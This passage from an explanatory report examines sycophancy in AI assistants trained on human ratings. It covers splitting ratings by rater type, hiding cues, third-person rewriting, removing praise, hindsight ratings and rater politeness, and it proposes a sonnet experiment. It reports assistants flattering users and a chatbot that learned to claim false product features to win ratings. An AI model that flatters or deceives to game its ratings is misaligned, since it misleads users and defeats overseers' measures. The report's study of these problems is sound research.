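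Coyne's proposal is to split the rating into separate questions and choose the raters for each. Factual accuracy calls for people with relevant knowledge, for example, while Coyne thinks the designers may largely decide matters of style. Applied to the meal-kit plan, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who could answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does each kit lose $2? | Someone who can check the figures | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences |
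| Does the reply fit the user's circumstances? | The user | Only the user knows about the supplier |
| Is "inspired" too gushing? | The company, informed by what users like | There is no correct tone, and the company has a reputation to protect |
| Is the risk of quitting worth taking? | The user, once they know about the loss | The user has to live with the result |

This would address several of the drawbacks above. The company would still learn what users want, but a user's pleasure at a compliment could no longer outweigh the arithmetic in judging whether the plan makes money. Outsiders would also be judging concrete questions such as accuracy, which is what they do best.

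However, Müller and colleagues also found a strong halo effect, where raters' overall impression of a conversation influenced their answers to more specific questions. Their scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system rose and fell together, as did their scores for accuracy, ease of use and usefulness. If one rater answers all the questions about a reply, a pleasant tone could raise its score for accuracy. Coyne's version is less vulnerable to this because each question would go to different people with different instructions, but it would need more raters and more computing.

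The company would still have to combine the answers. Suppose fact-checkers rate reply B 1 point higher than reply A, while users rate A 0.41 points higher than B. B gets the higher combined score if users have less than about 71% of the weight. A company that wants people to enjoy its product could give users more weight than that without anyone deciding that flattery matters more than accuracy. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting values, and leaves open whether using the wrong kind of rater helps explain sycophancy.

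One alternative is to require accuracy, so that a reply that hides the loss can't win however much users like it. That works for the $2, which anyone can check. It is harder when the user asks whether students will still want meal kits next year, because the people checking the reply would have only their own opinions to go on.

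## Hiding cues from the rater and delaying the rating

A company can also keep its existing raters and change what they see, when they rate or who asks them for the rating.

Suppose a user has written a sonnet for a competition, but it has 13 lines instead of 14, and the last line rhymes with nothing. The user gives it to an assistant, adds "I think this is the best thing I've written" and asks whether it is ready to send. In critique A, the assistant says the user has a rare ear for language and the sonnet is ready. In critique B, the assistant says the ending needs another line.

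### What a company can hide

In AI research, a "blind" comparison usually means that raters don't know which model wrote which reply, as in Chatbot Arena. This doesn't reduce the effect of flattery, because the user still reads that they have a rare ear for language and knows the compliment is about them. In the log-odds model, both the general appeal of warmth and the target effect stay the same.

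A company could hide two other things, whose work the critiques are about and the praise itself:

| What the company hides | What the rater sees | What can still sway the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each critique | The poem, the user's opinion of it and both critiques in full | The compliment, and A's agreement that the poem is good |
| Whose poem it is and what they think of it | An unsigned poem and both critiques | A's warmth, if the rater is an outsider. The author would recognise the poem |
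| The praise | The poem, the user's opinion and both critiques without compliments | A's assurance that the sonnet is ready |

Hiding who wrote the poem works only when the rater is an outsider, because users will know they wrote it however the conversation is edited. A company could delete "the best thing I've written" before showing the conversation to a stranger, so that the stranger doesn't choose A to spare the user's feelings. It would also have to change "you have a rare ear" to "the author has a rare ear", or the stranger could tell that the critique was addressed to the author.

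Hiding the user's opinion also removes information that the rater may need. If a poem is missing a line, a user who calls it their best work may need a gentler explanation than one who calls it a rough draft. A rater who can't see what the user said can count the lines but can't judge whether the tone suited the user.

Only the last option hides the compliment from the user. The user still sees the false claim that the sonnet is ready, and may be just as happy to read that.

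### Rewriting the request in the third person

A company can also hide from the assistant that a request is about the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues rewrote requests so that "I" became "someone" or "he", and gave both versions to 11 language models. In the sonnet example, the assistant would read that someone has written a poem and thinks it is their best.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models' replies showed each behaviour than people's replies did. Each figure is an average of the individual models' scores. "Posters in the wrong" are people whose conduct Reddit users had condemned.

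| Behaviour | Advice requests, first person | Advice requests, third person | Posters in the wrong, first person | Posters in the wrong, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 50 | 39 | 50 | 40 |
| Giving indirect advice | 63 | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| Accepting the framing | 28 | 25 | 34 | 42 |

The rewriting made the models less validating and more direct, but they were still far more validating and indirect than people. The models also became more likely to accept the poster's view of the problem when the poster was in the wrong. About half of that increase came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had previously accepted posters' framing less often than people did.

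Another test gave the models the same quarrel twice, told once by each side, and asked for a verdict. The models cleared both sides in 48% of cases when the requests were in the first person and 54% when they were in the third person, with Qwen accounting for about half of the rise. The models may tend to side with whoever's account they have read, as outside raters might. If they excused people only for being the user, the third-person rate should have been lower.

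The rewriting also didn't fully hide the user. Models often replied to "you" even though the request was about somebody else. More than 90% of the replies from Qwen and Gemini to third-person advice requests used "you" more than three times. In one published example, Claude read about a person who had cut off a friend and answered, "Your friend repeatedly ignored clear boundaries".

This method changes only the model's input. Users who read the critique still know it is about their own poem, and any praise left in it is still aimed at them. A company could use third-person requests to produce more critiques like B, but users who prefer A would still choose A when shown both. The company would do better to train the assistant to answer first-person requests the way it answers third-person ones, without using the users' ratings.

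### Taking the praise out

Researchers can measure how much praise affects a choice by showing people two replies that differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o answer them. A language model then rewrote each answer to make it more agreeable, and rewrote that version to remove the agreeableness. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

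Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the agreeable version about 50% of the time, as if the added flattery made no difference. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time.

The human result suggests that removing flattery would change little when the raters are outsiders. But with 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and training could greatly enlarge a preference of 55 or 60%. The added flattery was also crude. In an example about exercise, the agreeable version included the phrase "absolutely right to ask" and described the user's question as insightful, while the plain version just answered it. Raters might have responded better to a shorter compliment.

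These raters also had no stake in the opinions, because a model had written the questions. Someone who really thinks modern art is lazy might have chosen the agreeable answer more often. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about the general appeal of flattery but none about the target effect. No published study seems to have removed praise from replies and then asked the users they were addressed to to choose.

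The result for automated judges is more worrying, because the three tested favoured flattery addressed to someone else much more than people did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, a company that replaces its users with an automated judge has more reason to remove praise than one that hires human strangers.

Four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data, chose the agreeable version about as often overall as people did. But they often chose it in different pairs, which a company would miss if it checked only the totals. The matching totals therefore don't mean that the models had learned when people like agreement.

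Removing compliments before people rate the critiques also creates a problem later in training. The reward model learns only from critiques without compliments, but then has to score new ones that contain them. It has no ratings to learn from for such critiques, so it may favour compliments because of something it learned elsewhere. The company could also remove compliments from the new critiques before scoring them. The reward would then neither encourage nor discourage compliments, and in the idealised model of RLHF, an assistant that started out complimenting half its users would keep complimenting half of them. To make compliments rarer, the company needs some judgements of critiques that still contain them.

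Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to supply those judgements by adding pairs to the training data in which the version with an exaggerated feature was always marked as worse, then training the reward models further. They did this for flattery and four other features, including length and jargon. Averaged over all five, the gap between how often the models chose the exaggerated version and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

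A reward model trained this way may penalise deserved praise. If the user adds the missing line and the sonnet now works, "this ending is much stronger" is useful feedback because it tells the user what to keep. Removing that sentence from a critique would also lose this information. A company could partly avoid this by removing only praise of the person, such as "a rare ear for language", and keeping statements about the poem that a reader can check.

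### Rating after the result is known

The user may think better of critique B once the competition has returned the sonnet for being a line short. The user has to learn something like this during the delay, something that shows which critique was right, because waiting alone is not enough. In Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment, people favoured the flattering store more after three days than they did immediately.

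*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied ratings given in hindsight, mainly using an online shop. A chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the shopper had to ask about the features. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, when none of the three had it. After talking to the chatbot, the shopper decided whether to buy and compared the service with that of another chatbot.

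The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the decision. They trained another on ratings given after the shopper had learned whether the product met the requirement. To measure how well shoppers did, they scored each decision:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

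A shopper who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

With immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their scores fell below zero, which means they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and scores rose together. The same pattern appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and university courses.

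All of these shoppers were simulated. Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model, played the shopper, worked out what happened after the purchase and gave the ratings. But Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether they had bought a suitable product:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Average score | Buyers who returned the product |
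|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost identically. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a chatbot's false claims, but weaker evidence about flattery. The chatbot misled shoppers about facts they couldn't see, whereas the user with the sonnet could count the lines before rating. Hindsight helps the sonnet's rating only if the compliment kept the user from counting, or if rejection by the competition changes how much they value the compliment.

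Liang and colleagues also tested their models on a general benchmark that includes a measure of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700 and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667, both small changes. Hindsight training improved the benchmark's average hallucination score more, from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better).

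The simulation makes it practical to collect ratings in hindsight, since a company can't have thousands of people buy the wrong television. When people rate immediately, they have to guess how things will turn out, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too hopeful. The simulation also prevents this, because a separate model supplies the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating even if the simulated outcomes contain errors, provided that its words don't affect them.

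For the sonnet, a model could read the poem and the competition rules and predict that the judges will disqualify the poem for having 13 lines. If the user follows critique A and sends the poem unchanged, they see a simulated disqualification before they rate. The method is harder to trust when the outcome depends on taste, because a language model asked how judges would react might be too generous to every poem. The assistant couldn't exploit that by flattering the user, but the user would learn little about which critique was better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and complicated causes would need a more flexible simulation.

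Real outcomes avoid the simulator's mistakes but add luck to the rating. If 200 people enter the competition and one wins, 199 lose regardless of which critique they followed. A user who receives a bare rejection might mark down critique B even though its advice was right. A note from the judges about the missing line would be much more informative, but few real decisions come with one. Some flattery also has no visible consequences. If the user only reads the sonnet to their family, who clap politely, the user will favour critique A in hindsight.

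Users also have to come back to give the second rating, and those who do may not be typical. Someone whose poem the judges disqualified might return to complain or might stop using the assistant, and the company would hear only from those who returned.

### Who asks for the rating

People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks "How did I do?" than when a third party asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people did a task with a computer that displayed only text, then rated its performance, answering on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

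If users are polite to an assistant in this way, the assistant would get better ratings by asking for them itself, for example by ending a critique with "Was this helpful?" A company could fix this cheaply by asking for the rating on a separate page that doesn't look or sound like the assistant.

The original effect may not be real, however, or may have disappeared. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text experiment with 132 people. As in the original, a computer taught them facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated it on the same computer or on an identical one next door:

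| Experiment | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 people per group | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Repeat, 74 and 58 people | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original study had only ten people in each group, so it could easily have exaggerated the effect or found one by chance. The repeat study was large enough to rule out anything close to the original difference. A rough calculation from its published statistics puts the politeness effect at no more than about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with about 1.6 in the original.

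Heyselaar offers another explanation, that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. An earlier study, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, doesn't fit this explanation well. Its 25 participants had never used a handheld computer, but they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present.

Neither result settles the question for AI assistants. Heyselaar used an ordinary desktop computer that called itself "this computer" and expressed no emotion, whereas an assistant says "I" and can sound pleased to help. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction by moving the rating question out of the chat.

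Heyselaar also mentions a possible flaw in the replication. People now assume that computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines in case the first one had access to their answers. Users of an assistant could likewise assume that a separate rating page is connected to it, especially if the page carries the company's logo.

Politeness probably matters less when users compare two replies than when they rate one. Someone who is polite to the assistant has no reason to favour one reply over the other, since both came from it. With a thumbs-up button, politeness could raise the ratings of all replies, which wouldn't affect training much if they all rose equally. But it would encourage flattery if people were more polite to an assistant that had just complimented them, as the reciprocity explanation suggests. In that case, moving the rating question would help, but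 fewer people might answer it.

### An experiment on role and blinding

A single experiment could measure how much the rater's role and the praise each affect ratings, and whether praise sways the person it is aimed at more than it sways other raters. Every participant would first write a sonnet for a small prize, so that they cared about it. An assistant would write two critiques of each poem, one accurate and the other flattering and wrong about a fault that anyone can check, such as a missing line. The researchers would also make a version of the flattering critique without the praise, using a double rewrite like Bharadwaj and colleagues'.

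Chance would then decide each participant's role. Users would choose between critiques of their own poem. Role-playing raters would see the same critiques of the same poems and judge as if they had written the poem, while third-party raters would judge which critique served the author better. Half of each group would see the praise and half would not, which makes six groups:

| Role | Praise kept | Praise removed |
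|---|---|---|
| User | Own poem, flattering critique intact | Own poem, compliments deleted |
| Role-playing rater | Someone else's poem, judged as if their own | The same, compliments deleted |
| Third-party rater | Someone else's poem, judged for its author | The same, compliments deleted |

Since everyone writes a poem, the groups wouldn't differ in skill or in willingness to write one. But the outsiders would be rival poets, and envy might make them harsher than ordinary paid raters. Comparing them with another group that hadn't written anything would show how much harsher.

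Other people, who take no part in choosing, would score each critique for accuracy. These scores are needed because careless raters could look like raters who resist flattery. If users choose the flattering critique 57% of the time and outsiders choose at random, the outsiders will choose it 50% of the time, which seems like an improvement. But random choosers would also fail to prefer an accurate critique when neither critique contained praise. Careless rating is a real possibility, since *Online vs Offline* (2024), a study of social chatbots, found that outside raters agreed little with one another and were a poor guide to users' own experience.

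The researchers should also include some pairs in which the accurate critique contains the compliment. If third-party raters marked down those critiques too, the company would know that users would lose some deserved praise if it relied on these raters.

The number of participants depends on how big a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups that choose the flattering critique with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately:

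$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. In the log-odds model's invented numbers, 57.4% of users and 42.6% of third parties chose the flattering reply. Detecting that difference would take about 175 raters per group. If the true figures were 52.5% and 47.5%, it would take about 1,570 per group, because a difference one-third as large needs roughly nine times as many people.

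Those sample sizes are large enough to compare users with outsiders when both see the praise, but not to show that praise caused the difference, since users might prefer the wrong critique simply because it says their poem is finished. To show that praise was the cause, the researchers have to subtract the difference that remains without it, and this extra comparison adds uncertainty. If both groups chose the flattering critique 38% of the time without its compliments, as the log-odds model implies, each group would need about 344 people, or roughly 2,060 across all six. Detecting the smaller difference would take close to 19,000 people in total.

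These calculations assume that each person makes one choice. Outsiders could judge ten poems each, which would cut the number needed, though by less than a factor of ten because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. This would save less effort with users, because each would have to write ten sonnets and care about all of them.
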